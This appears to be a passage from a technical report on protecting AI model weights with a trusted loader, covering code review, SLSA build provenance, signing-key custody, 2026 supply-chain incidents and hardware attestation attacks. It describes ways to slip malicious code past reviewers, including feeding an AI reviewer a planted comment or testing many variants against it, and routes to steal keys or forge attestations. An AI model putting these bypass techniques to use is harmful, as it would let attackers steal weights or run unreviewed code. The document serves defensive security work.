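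The provenance records were accurate. The record for version 3.6.1 of the `types` package lists the repository, the commit and the branch, `oidc-61fff775`, which existed for about a second. Anyone who compared that branch name with the release branch's would have noticed the problem, but npm did not compare them, and most people who install packages don't either. Unit 42 (2026), the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, agrees that Red Hat's pipeline built the packages.

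The attacker kept pushing for about nine and a half hours. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions, which stole passwords and other credentials from the machines that installed them. Wiz put the packages' combined downloads at about 80,000 a week. Red Hat found no malicious version in any of its products and closed the incident on 17 June.

Suppose a loader's signing service signs anything its build service produces from the right repository. An attacker with one engineer's account could push a program to a new branch and get it signed, and the loader would run it next to the weights. The review rule would not stop this because it covers only the production branch. The signing service would refuse the program if it accepted only builds from that branch. If it also required a source summary, it would catch a change that someone added to the production branch while the review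 rule was off.

SLSA (2026) recommends this combination of source records and build provenance. It doesn't stop every attack. In the TanStack attack of May 2026 (covered in a later section), the provenance listed the correct branch because the attacker had got inside the build.

The Red Hat attacker also added files to existing working branches, and these files ran malware when an engineer opened the folder in VS Code or started a coding agent there. A reviewer who opened such a branch to examine a change could lose control of her account, which would give the attacker the two accounts he needs to get past a one-reviewer rule. BoostSecurity does not report that this happened, but a developer could guard against it by having reviewers read changes in a browser or on an isolated machine.

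### How often reviewers notice a flaw

Once nobody can avoid review, the control depends on what reviewers notice, and the experimental results are not encouraging. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 146 participants reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, a common and fairly simple flaw. Many who missed it at first found it after being warned that the code contained a vulnerability, but 60 participants (41%) still could not. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), summarizing earlier research, likewise says that developers often miss easy flaws but that many more find them once they know a flaw is there.

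*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 150 participants, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Unless that figure refers to odds, at least seven in eight reviewers missed the vulnerability without the instruction, because a probability can rise eightfold only from 12.5% or less. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the code, did not significantly improve detection further.

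The instruction takes almost no effort to give, so a developer should give it to anyone who reviews loader programs. The detection rates are harder to apply to a company's own reviews, because its engineers know the code better than participants in an online experiment, but a malicious colleague will hide her flaw more carefully than the experimenters did.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examines code reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. From 404,878 reviews, the researchers identified 516 that had caught a security defect and compared them with reviews that had missed 239 such defects. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change covered more directories, which is a reason to keep changes small. These counts can't be used to estimate the share of security defects that reviewers catch, because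 the researchers selected the two groups by outcome and neither group includes defects that nobody has found.

None of these studies measures how often two reviewers miss the same deliberately hidden flaw. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on that rate. If, hypothetically, each reviewer misses 60% of hidden flaws and their misses are independent, both will miss 36% of them (0.6 × 0.6).

Now suppose that no reviewer can spot 40% of flaws, perhaps because they involve hardware behaviour that nobody on the team understands, and that each reviewer misses a third of the rest. One reviewer still misses 60% of all flaws (40% plus a third of the remaining 60%), while two reviewers together miss about 47% (40% plus a ninth of the remaining 60%).

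| Reviewers | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 40% of flaws are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 22% | 42% |
| 5 | 8% | 40% |

The second column of percentages seems more realistic, because colleagues usually share training, tools and assumptions. It may even be too optimistic if each reviewer reads less carefully because she expects the other to catch problems. A developer would probably gain more by choosing reviewers with different knowledge, such as an accelerator specialist and a security engineer, than by adding a third person from the same team.

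### XZ Utils and files that reviewers cannot read

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 shows that a flaw can be nearly invisible to anyone reading source code. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust and became a co-maintainer. Jia Tan then added two files that looked like compressed samples for testing but contained hidden code.

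The script that extracted this code was in the release archives of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, but not in the public repository. Several Linux distributions built their software from the archives. On some of them, the program that handles remote logins loaded the resulting library, which let the holder of a secret key run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins took about half a second longer than usual. He investigated and published his findings on 29 March 2024.

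Jia Tan could add changes without anyone's approval, so this was not a failure of two-person review. But a second reviewer reading the repository would have seen two unreadable test files and no script that used them. SLSA has a similar gap, because it requires source systems to display changes in readable form only for plain text files and merely recommends it for others. Two people can therefore give a Level 4 approval to a file that neither can read.

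A loader's pipeline could reject such files unless the reviewed source also contains the code that generates them. The pipeline should also build only from the reviewed repository, never from a separately prepared archive. Outside libraries remain a problem, since the developer's engineers are unlikely to read all of them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing as much third-party code from the trusted program as possible and auditing the rest.

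### Code written by AI

Review rules generally assume that the author of a change knows what is in it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This self-reported figure doesn't single out programs for a trusted loader, but if the share is close to that high for them, Claude, rather than a person, usually writes the changes.

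When one engineer approves a change that another wrote, two people have seen it, but only one has if a model wrote the change. The records may not show the difference, because SLSA counts the person who uploads a change as one of the two, even if that person hasn't read it.

| Writer | Uploader | Approval | People who have read the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The same engineer | One colleague | 2 |
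| Model | Engineer who reads the code | One colleague | 2 |
| Model | Engineer who doesn't read the code | One colleague | 1 |
| Model | The model's own account | One engineer | 1 |
| Model | The model's own account | Two engineers | 2 |

The table assumes that everyone who approves a change also reads it. The fourth case would fail Level 4 unless the organisation has exempted the model's account as a trusted robot. Without that exemption, the model's changes need two human reviewers, because a model is not a trusted person. The third case passes, although just as few people have read the code.

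A developer could require two reviewers besides the uploader for every change to a loader program, so that two people should read the code no matter who wrote it. This is simpler than asking engineers to label changes that a model wrote and requiring an extra approval for those. Labels are also unreliable, because an engineer in a hurry can leave one off and a dishonest engineer certainly will.

The source system must also authenticate a model's account, because the author's name in a commit (a recorded change) is text that anyone can enter. Unit 42 found that malware in an April 2026 campaign added commits under the name "claude", with a message about routine dependency updates. Colleagues used to seeing such commits from a real coding agent might not examine them closely.

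AI also increases the amount of code to review. Suppose each of ten engineers submits 200 lines a day and two colleagues read every line, so each engineer reads 400 lines a day. If models triple the output, each engineer has to read 1,200 lines from colleagues, plus the 600 model-written lines they submit themselves. Either changes wait longer or people read them less carefully, and a company under pressure to release will find it hard to accept the delay. A small loader with few programs helps because the developer can protect reviewers' time for that code even if it relaxes review elsewhere.

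### AI reviewers

A model can read every line of every change without getting tired. The developer can tell it to look for security flaws each time, an instruction that greatly helped human reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. A model may also catch flaws that people miss. In the illustration where 40% of flaws were invisible to every human reviewer, adding a model that caught a quarter of those flaws and no others would reduce the share missed by two human reviewers from about 47% to 37%. A third human reviewer would reduce it only to 42%.

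These are good reasons to add an AI reviewer, but not to count it as one of the two people. An attacker with access to the same model can privately test variants of his malicious change until one passes. Trying that many variants on a human colleague would make her suspicious. Suppose the model misses each variant with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one variant passes is then 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50.

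He can also address the model directly. He might write in a code comment that the security team has already checked this function. A person reading the comment would wonder why it was there, but a model might follow it.

If the engineer who wrote a change can also edit the AI reviewer's prompt or choose which model does the review, she effectively gives the second approval herself. SLSA requires that no one person be able to influence a trusted robot's identity or code. If the reviewing model also wrote the code, it may repeat its mistakes in the review.

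An AI reviewer could block a change until a human reviewer answers its objection in writing, but its approval would not count toward the required approvals. An attacker who fooled the model would still have to get the change past two people.

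## Building the reviewed source and signing the result

Reviewers read source code, but the loader runs a compiled program. A build service compiles the source using outside libraries and tools that the reviewers may never have read, and a signing service then signs the result with a key that an attacker may be able to reach. The signed program can therefore contain malicious code even if two engineers carefully read every line of the change.

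### From an approved commit to a signed program

Suppose two colleagues have approved the engineer's faster matrix-multiplication code, and the repository has stored it as commit `7b1e...03dd`. A careful pipeline would then take these steps:

1. The build service fetches the commit by that identifier, which is a hash. If it asked for the latest commit on the production branch instead, it might build a different change from the one whose approvals it had checked.
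2. It fetches the outside libraries, the compiler and the other tools that the build needs. A file in the repository lists the exact version and hash of each one, and the build stops if anything doesn't match.
3. It starts a new virtual machine, builds the program there without a network connection, and deletes the machine afterwards.
4. A protected part of the build service, which the build itself can't alter, writes and signs a provenance record.
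5. The build service sends the program's hash and the record to the signing service, a separate system with different administrators.
6. The signing service checks the record and the evidence of review, writes the manifest that the loader will read, and signs it.

The signing service should write the manifest because a build job could mislabel its own output. For example, a job that builds a memory-dumping tool for test machines could set the tool's `purpose` field to "production inference". The signing service can instead work out the purpose from the repository and branch in the record.

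The build service and the signing service each have a signing key. An attacker who steals the build service's key can forge provenance records to get the signing service to sign his program. Stealing the signing service's key would let him sign the program directly.

The hashes also need to be strong. Git, the version-control system that most developers use, has traditionally identified commits by SHA-1, and researchers have created different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The example in the provenance documentation for Chromium's build system also uses a SHA-1 hash. Git now has defences against the known attacks, but a cautious team could also record a SHA-256 hash of the source files.

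### Pinning the dependencies

A dependency is outside code that a program or its build needs. An engineer can request one by a movable label, called a floating tag, or pin it to a hash. If she pins it, the build will keep fetching the same version even if an attacker takes over the publisher's account and releases a malicious one.

Build instructions have dependencies too. On GitHub, a workflow (a file of build instructions) can call actions, which are ready-made steps that other people wrote. An action runs inside the build job, so it can alter the program even if the program isn't supposed to include any of the action's code. SLSA therefore recommends pinning actions by hash as well.

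Pinning keeps a dependency from changing, but it doesn't show that the pinned version is safe. An engineer will eventually update it, and reviewers will see only a new version number and hash, even though thousands of lines of code may have changed. If the newest release is malicious at that time, the pipeline will pin it.

A minimum release age reduces this risk. With a minimum of seven days, for example, the package manager ignores any release less than a week old, which gives other people time to discover an attack. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so engineers need a way to make exceptions, which should go through review. A developer can also keep its own copies of approved dependencies and let build machines fetch only from those copies.

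### What a provenance record contains

The following record for the engineer's program uses SLSA's field names and invented values. Real records use web addresses for several of these values.

```
subject
  name               matmul-fast
  sha256             9f2c...e41a
buildDefinition
  buildType          accelerator-program-v1
  externalParameters
    repository       accelerator-programs
    ref              refs/heads/production
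  resolvedDependencies
    source           gitCommit 7b1e...03dd
    chip-compiler    sha256 c05a...91f7
runDetails
  builder.id         isolated-release-builder
  metadata
    invocationId     build-48213
    startedOn        2026-10-05T12:02:11Z
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `subject` | The program that the record describes, with its hash |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters |
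| `externalParameters` | The settings that whoever started the build could choose |
| `resolvedDependencies` | What the build fetched, including the exact source revision |
| `builder.id` | The build platform, including everything and everyone that could corrupt its work |
| `metadata` | The particular run and its time, which help investigators find the logs |

SLSA recommends keeping the external parameters few and simple. An engineer can put compiler settings in a file next to the source code instead of passing them in separately. The two reviewers then see any change to them, and the signing service only has to compare the repository and branch with expected values.

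The dependency list may be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at its highest build level. For example, if a script downloads a second script during the build, the second script may be missing from the list. An empty or short list is therefore weak evidence that a build used few outside files. The list is more reliable when the build machine has no network connection, because the build can then use only files that the build service has fetched for it.

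SLSA also lets the build job itself report the hash in `subject`. This adds little risk, because a malicious job could just as easily copy in a file from elsewhere and present it as its output, and an independently computed hash of that file would still be correct. For the same reason, the record can correctly name the reviewed commit even when the program doesn't match it. A malicious compiler, for instance, could read the engineer's source and write out a different program.

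SLSA's standard fields don't cover code review. A build platform may add its own fields, and SLSA gives `examplebuilder_isCodeReviewed` as an example name. Such a field would be only as reliable as the platform's information about the repository, so the signing service still needs the source system's signed summary.

### SLSA's three build levels

SLSA rates builds separately from source code. Its build levels measure how hard it is to forge a provenance record or tamper with a build.

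| Build level | Main requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as building the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets away from them | Tampering during the build |

At Level 1, the record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge, according to SLSA. At Level 2, the platform must have some control that stops people who run builds from altering the record. The control may be weak, but it is meant to deter people such as employees who could lose their jobs. At Level 3, forging the record should require a flaw in the platform that most attackers could not exploit.

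Level 3 comes with five isolation requirements, which SLSA applies even to builds within the same project:

- A build can't read the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance records.
- Builds that run at the same time can't affect each other, for example by altering memory on a shared machine.
- A build can't leave anything behind that changes a later build, so each one gets a fresh environment.
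- A build can't put false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- The platform doesn't let anyone influence a build remotely unless the record lists that influence as an external parameter.

The rule about caches blocks an easy way to bypass review. A cache stores intermediate results so that later builds can skip some of the work. An attacker with one engineer's account could start a build on an experimental branch, where no review rule applies, and have it save a tampered copy of a maths library in the cache under the name that the production build will look for. The production build would then fetch the reviewed source but include the tampered library from the cache. Level 3 requires a build to give the same output whether or not it uses the cache. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to prevent other builds from writing to the cache that production builds use, though this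 makes builds somewhat slower.

Level 3 doesn't protect against a malicious administrator of the build platform, and it allows builds to use the network. It also guarantees only that a well-intentioned build runs securely. If the build instructions download a malicious library, a Level 3 platform will isolate the build but still run those instructions. The ban on reading secrets covers only the platform's own keys, so an engineer could still place the program-signing key inside a build job, where every library in the job could read it.

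Under SLSA, a consumer at Level 2 trusts each developer who can influence the pipeline, while a consumer at Level 3 trusts the platform. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so the consumer trusts whoever controls that workflow. For a loader's pipeline, a small group separate from the engineers who write the programs would ideally control it.

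A claimed level also needs checking. After attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in May 2026, several reports said the packages had valid Level 3 records. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were genuine but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

One project can also build at two SLSA levels. Ghaf is an open-source platform for secure devices, and its *SLSA Framework* reports Level 1 for daily builds and Level 3 for releases, which are built in environments created from scratch. If a build platform has modes that differ in security, SLSA requires a different `builder.id` for each one. A loader's signing service could then refuse all daily builds by checking that field.

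The levels also barely cover the state of the build machine. SLSA's draft *Build Environment track* would let people validate the integrity of the environment where a build runs. This would be useful for a pipeline that signs code for secret weights, because someone who tampers with the virtual machine's starting image can alter every program built from it.

### Who can misuse the signing key

Anthropic says its continuous integration server signs the programs, but doesn't describe in its post how the server holds the key. How the server holds the key affects which people and programs can misuse it.

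| Arrangement | Who can copy the key | Who can get a malicious program signed |
|---|---|---|
| A secret inside the build job | Any code that runs in the job, and the build service's administrators | The same, and anyone who can edit the build instructions |
| A hardware security module behind a signing service | Practically nobody | Anyone whose requests the service accepts, and its administrators |
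| A short-lived certificate for a workflow | Code in the job, but the certificate soon expires | Code in the approved workflow, and whoever controls the systems that vouch for it |
| Several keys that must sign together | Whoever can reach each key | Enough keyholders acting together, or a thief with enough keys |

Putting the signing key in the build job is the easiest arrangement to set up. The build service stores the key as a secret and gives it to the job that needs it. But the job may also run hundreds of outside libraries, and any of them could send the key to an attacker. The attacker could then sign programs on their own computer until the developer found out and made every loader reject the key.

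A hardware security module is a device that stores a private key and signs with it without releasing it. An attacker who breaks into the signing service can't extract the key, but he can use the module to sign his own program. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key. They cite a 2008 attack on Red Hat in which the attacker got several malicious versions of the remote-login software OpenSSH signed. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe because extracting it from its custom hardware required physical access.

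Samuel and colleagues are right about what a loader would detect, but the hardware still helps the developer recover. Once engineers remove the attacker, he can't sign anything more, and if the service kept reliable logs, they can list what he signed. They would have no such list if he had stolen the key. In the same month as the Red Hat attack, an attacker compromised the server that signed software for Fedora, another Linux distribution. Only a passphrase, which staff typed on that server, protected Fedora's key. Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one. If the attacker had obtained the passphrase, he could have signed a fake package the same way.

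The module is therefore only as useful as the signing service's checks. If the service signs any hash that a build job sends it, malicious code in the job can get a program signed without seeing the key. Even if the service checks the provenance record first, it would still sign a program that a malicious dependency had altered inside an approved build.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. The build job creates a new key pair and requests an identity token from the build service. According to Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio*, the token includes information about the workflow and the source repository. The job presents the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking the new public key to that identity. The job then signs the program and discards the private key. Certificates last 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *A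 Free-to-Use CA For Code Signing*, so a thief who finds the key the next day can't use it to make an acceptable signature.

An attacker already inside a release job needs only a few seconds to misuse its signing identity. The TanStack attackers took an identity token from a running release job's memory and used it to sign their packages through Sigstore. Anyone who controls the build service's identity system or Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, could also obtain a certificate in the workflow's name. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions look after the system's root of trust.

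Sigstore's approach would also complicate a trusted loader, which would have to check a chain of certificates and the identity in the last one. Because that certificate expires within minutes but the program may run for months, the loader would also need proof that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, such as an entry in a transparency log. A developer could instead have the signing service check the workflow identity before signing. The service would accept requests only from a job whose token shows that it belongs to the production workflow, then sign with a key in a hardware module. The loader would check one ordinary signature, and the build job would hold no permanent password for the signing service.

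### Requiring several signatures

The Update Framework (TUF), which Samuel and colleagues designed, can require several keys to sign the same file. According to TUF's *Roles and metadata*, the highest role, "root", lists the trusted keys for every other role and the threshold, which is the number of those keys that must sign. The "targets" role signs a list of the files for release and their hashes. If targets has three keys and a threshold of two, a thief with one key can't release anything.

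*Offline Factory TUF Keys*, documentation from the device-software company Foundries.io, describes a working system with separate rules for test and production releases. The rules are almost identical, but a production release needs signatures from two keys. A customer's administrator holds one of those keys offline, so someone who breaks into only the build service can't produce a valid production release.

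The protection a signing threshold gives depends on which role has it. The *Signing Keys* guide for RSTUF, a service for running TUF, describes an organisation with five root keys and a threshold of two. But a single online key signs for the targets role, so someone who misuses that key can release a malicious file without involving any of the five keyholders. The keyholders can later replace the key, but the file may already have run.

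TUF's *Security* says that keys in automated use should not pose an immediate risk if an attacker obtains them. A developer that releases new accelerator programs every day will find this hard to follow. If a person must sign each program with an offline key, releases wait for her, and she will probably soon sign whatever hash appears on her screen. Two automated signing services are faster, but they need different administrators and separate machines, or an attacker who takes over one will get the other. Each service should also check the program independently, because if they rely on the same provenance record from the same build service, one compromised build will get both signatures.

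### OpenAI's certificate replacements in 2026

OpenAI replaced signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026, after attacks on outside libraries. The certificates were for consumer apps, not inference programs, and OpenAI reported no evidence in either case that attackers had reached user data or altered its software. The incidents are still relevant because they show how malicious code could get within reach of a major AI developer's signing keys.

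The first attack began outside the company, with Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. According to Techzine's *OpenAI replaces certificates following Axios incident* (2026), attackers posing as a business partner got access to an Axios developer's account and published a version of the library that could give them remote control of a computer. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

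On 31 March, a GitHub workflow that OpenAI used in signing its macOS apps downloaded and ran the malicious version of Axios, 1.14.1. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the signing certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and two versions of the coding tool Codex. By default, macOS blocks apps that lack notarization, a check by Apple. A thief with the signing material could have made malware look like a genuine OpenAI app.

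OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the workflow loaded the certificate into the job, and the order of the job's steps. This is plausible, since malware that finishes before the certificate is loaded cannot steal it. But the outcome then depended on timing, and OpenAI sensibly treated the certificate as compromised anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, issued new builds with a new certificate, and checked every past notarization, finding none that were unexpected.

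The company named a misconfigured workflow as the root cause. An action in the workflow used a floating tag instead of a commit hash, and the workflow had no minimum release age for new packages. The missing minimum age may have mattered more, because a pinned action can still install the newest version of a library when it runs. A minimum age of even one day would probably have kept out the version that attackers had published that same day. Level 3 isolation would not have helped, because the workflow itself requested the library.

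The second incident followed within six weeks. On 11 May, attackers published the malicious TanStack packages, which reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The malware then got into some of the internal source repositories those employees could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware stole "only limited credential material" from these repositories.

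The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products on iOS, macOS and Windows. The post's question-and-answer section adds Android and says that the signing keys "were impacted". OpenAI doesn't state whether the keys were stolen or whether they were encrypted, but it found no malicious software signed with them. It replaced the certificates on every platform.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun to introduce, in phases, a minimum release age for new packages and software that checks where they come from. The two devices did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the download. The company had also been tightening protection of credentials in its build pipeline, but that couldn't protect a copy of a key in a source repository. Every engineer who can read the repository can copy the key, and so can malware on any of their laptops. Deleting the file doesn't remove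 the key from the repository, because version control keeps old revisions.

The version numbers in the two posts suggest that the macOS certificate OpenAI withdrew after the TanStack attack was the one it had introduced after the Axios attack. If so, OpenAI had to treat the replacement as compromised too after only a few weeks. The malware could not have copied a key held in a hardware module in either incident, although the malicious Axios version might still have requested a signature while the workflow was running.

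OpenAI gave Mac users until 8 May to update after the first incident and until 12 June after the second, because revoking a certificate can stop people from installing or first opening apps signed with it. It could wait because it had blocked new notarizations under the old certificates, so macOS would reject a thief's newly signed app by default. A trusted loader that checks only one signature has no second check like notarization. If the signing key leaked, the developer would have to make every loader reject it immediately, and programs already signed with it would stop loading until the pipeline re-signed them.

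## Releasing keys only to approved software, and withdrawing approval

An intruder who controls an inference server can run a copy of the loader with the signature check removed, and may already have the encrypted weights. He would then need only the decryption key, so the acceptance rule doesn't protect the weights if an altered loader can get that key.

The key server has to distinguish the approved loader from the altered one using only a message sent over a network that the intruder may control. It therefore needs proof that the intruder can't fake.

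### Measured boot and hardware attestation

When a machine starts, its built-in firmware runs a boot program, which runs the operating system's kernel, which runs the loader. In a measured boot, each of these stages hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that keeps the hashes in registers.

Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. The TPM combines each new hash with the value already there:

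```
new value = hash(old value, new hash)
```

If an intruder alters the kernel, the boot program sends a different hash and the register ends up with a different value. The intruder can make the altered kernel send more hashes, but can't find ones that restore the expected value, because that would mean running the hash function backwards.

Nothing measures the first code that runs at boot, so the developer has to trust its supplier, which is Amazon in the case of the cloud service AWS. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the registers for the earliest boot code hold constant values so that Amazon can update this code safely. Customers therefore can't use those registers to detect a change to it.

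The final step is to produce a hardware attestation by signing the register values with a key rooted in hardware. AWS began offering this for its ordinary virtual machines in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). Before that, customers could configure a machine to keep their own administrators out, but nobody else could verify that they had done so.

Anthropic's sketch uses a TPM in the same way. The company says the final hash shows that the loader's server is isolated as expected, runs signed and reviewed code, and has debugging turned off. Strictly, the hash shows only which software and settings the machine started with. The engineers' review has to be inferred from how the hash got onto the key server's list. The measurement also covers only startup, so it stays the same if an intruder later exploits a bug in the running loader.

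### How the key reaches the right machine

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an exchange that works even though the intruder carries the messages:

1. The loader creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. It requests a hardware attestation that includes the public key.
3. It sends the hardware attestation to the key server through the untrusted server.
4. The key server verifies the signature and compares the measurements with its policy.
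5. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the loader's public key and sends it back.
6. The loader decrypts the reply and can then decrypt the weights.

The intruder can copy the reply but can't read it. If he replaces the public key with his own, the signature on the hardware attestation no longer matches. AWS's key server, the Key Management Service (KMS), encrypts its reply this way automatically, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*.

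An intruder could also save an old hardware attestation and send it again. The usual defence is a nonce, a random number that the key server issues and the machine must include in its answer. AWS supports a nonce for other services but says KMS doesn't use one. Resending the attestation would help the intruder only if he had also stolen the old machine's private key, because KMS would encrypt its reply to that machine's public key.

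### Approving one loader or everything a signer has signed

The key server's policy can approve only a loader with an exact measurement, or any loader that a particular signer has signed. AWS supports both options for Nitro Enclaves, its isolated virtual machines. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists one measurement for the contents of the image (the packaged software) and another for the signer's certificate.

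| The policy approves | To release a new loader | To shut out an old loader |
|---|---|---|
| An exact measurement | Add the new measurement to the policy | Delete the old measurement |
| Anything signed under one certificate | Sign it, with no change to the policy | Replace the certificate and re-sign every loader still in use |

For the best flexibility, AWS recommends checking the signing certificate and the role that the customer has assigned to the host machine. That is sensible for a service whose image changes every day, but a trusted loader should change rarely and so gains little from the flexibility. Approving a signer also creates a serious risk if the same pipeline signs both programs and loaders. An attacker who controls that pipeline can sign a loader with no acceptance rule, and the key server will release the keys to it. If the policy instead approves only an exact measurement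 of the loader, the attacker also has to get the policy changed.

As with a list of approved program hashes, the person who adds an exact measurement can't tell by looking at it whether it matches the reviewed source. The most direct way to check is with a reproducible build, which produces identical bytes each time someone repeats it.

The policy also has to include every measurement that matters. An advisory republished by the security company Miggo describes policies that checked the hash of the boot program but not a separate measurement of the options passed to it. Someone with control of the customer's account could use those options to turn off an integrity check on the system's files without changing the boot program's hash. The tool that computes the expected measurements now includes the measurement of the options, and AWS's sample policy checks both.

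### Editing the policy

An attacker who can edit a key's policy can get the model weights without altering the loader. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the key that protects them. He then edits the key's policy to give himself permission to decrypt, and downloads the model, bypassing the signatures, reviews and hardware attestation.

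The default settings don't prevent this. If a customer creates a key without writing a policy, AWS supplies one that gives the owning account full access, including decryption. AWS recommends narrower permissions and shows how to exclude decryption. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights, so who can edit it matters as much as the policy itself.

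A developer can require two people to approve each policy change, as it does for code. The system that enforces this rule should have different administrators from the signing pipeline. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the pipeline can approve their own loader as well as sign their own programs.

Moving the key server also changes who could misuse it. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider can reach it, and so can an attacker with access to the developer's cloud account. Running the key server on the developer's own machine removes both routes of access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this eliminates the risk of malicious policy edits. That seems too strong, because the developer's own administrators can still change the rules. The developer also has to secure a connection over an outside network, protect the keys and check hardware attestations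 correctly. A mistake in checking attestations could let an altered loader pass.

The remaining option is to run the key server inside the trusted environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. Such a server is awkward to build because some of these environments have no permanent storage, so it may have to keep its keys in encrypted memory and stay on all the time.

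For especially risky models, the whitepaper suggests keeping the key server offline except when a loader needs to decrypt the weights. This would suit a model that runs on a few machines and seldom restarts. In a large service, some machine is probably always starting, so the key server would rarely be offline. Logging every decryption is useful in either case, since a request at an odd hour from an unfamiliar machine may be the first sign of theft.

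According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device checks each server's hardware attestation against a public log of releases and encrypts the request only to servers that pass. Apple therefore has no central key policy for user data that an administrator could edit. This method is harder to apply to model weights, because the developer, not the user, decides which machines may decrypt them.

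### Debug mode

Engineers sometimes need a debug mode to read the memory of a loader that keeps crashing. That memory would include the weights if the key server had released the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a loader in debug mode can decrypt the weights, they can probably be decrypted outside the trusted environment as well.

A Nitro Enclave in debug mode reports measurements that are all zeros. These match no real image, so a policy that names a real measurement rejects the enclave.

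Other systems rely more on the person who writes the policy to include the right checks. Google Cloud's Confidential Space, a service for processing several parties' private data, has separate production and debug images. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* describes a field that shows which image is running, and the policy has to check it. In a July 2025 audit, NCC Group (2025) warned that a trust policy without the right check could give a workload on a debug image access to resources in AWS. The hardware attestation would be accurate, but the policy would not check the relevant part of it.

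The safest arrangement for a trusted loader is to give debug machines their own keys and a small dummy model. A mistake in the policy then exposes only the dummy.

### Forged hardware attestation

An attacker who can forge a hardware attestation can claim that an altered loader is the approved one. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed that forging an attestation costs far less than people had assumed. The attacks targeted Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor features behind many trusted execution environments.

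| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the server's motherboard | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Theft of the key that signs SGX hardware attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Forged SGX and TDX hardware attestations, and theft of secret keys from an AMD-protected machine |

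Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. They suggest that maintenance staff in a data centre, or a government, could carry it out, and say that it leaves no trace. Intel confirms that Battering RAM and WireTap can reach the keys that sign SGX hardware attestations.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with the stolen key could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), so an operator could hope that newer machines were safe.

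TEE.fail ended that hope in late October by breaking the security of servers with DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They took a key from a fully updated Intel machine. They also passed NVIDIA's check for confidential computing by presenting another computer's hardware attestation while running their own workload unprotected.

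With a stolen key, an attacker can sign false statements on any processor. He could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and pose as a machine in the developer's data centre. A key server that accepts any genuine Intel processor would accept his false statements. Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some operators are adopting: verifying that the hardware is in a secure location, and accepting only processors from an approved list. A developer that knows which machines it rents should be able to keep such a list.

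Neither defence helps if the attacker has physical access to one of the listed machines. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that an update to the processor's internal code can't fix the memory encryption in current processors. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that SGX is still not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. This leaves physical security to whoever runs the data centre.

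Anthropic's sketch also leaves both the physical data centre and the hypervisor to its compute providers for now, instead of relying on encrypted memory. The 2025 attacks didn't target a TPM-based design like Anthropic's, but that is little reassurance, because a physical attacker doesn't have to defeat any encryption if the server's memory is unencrypted.

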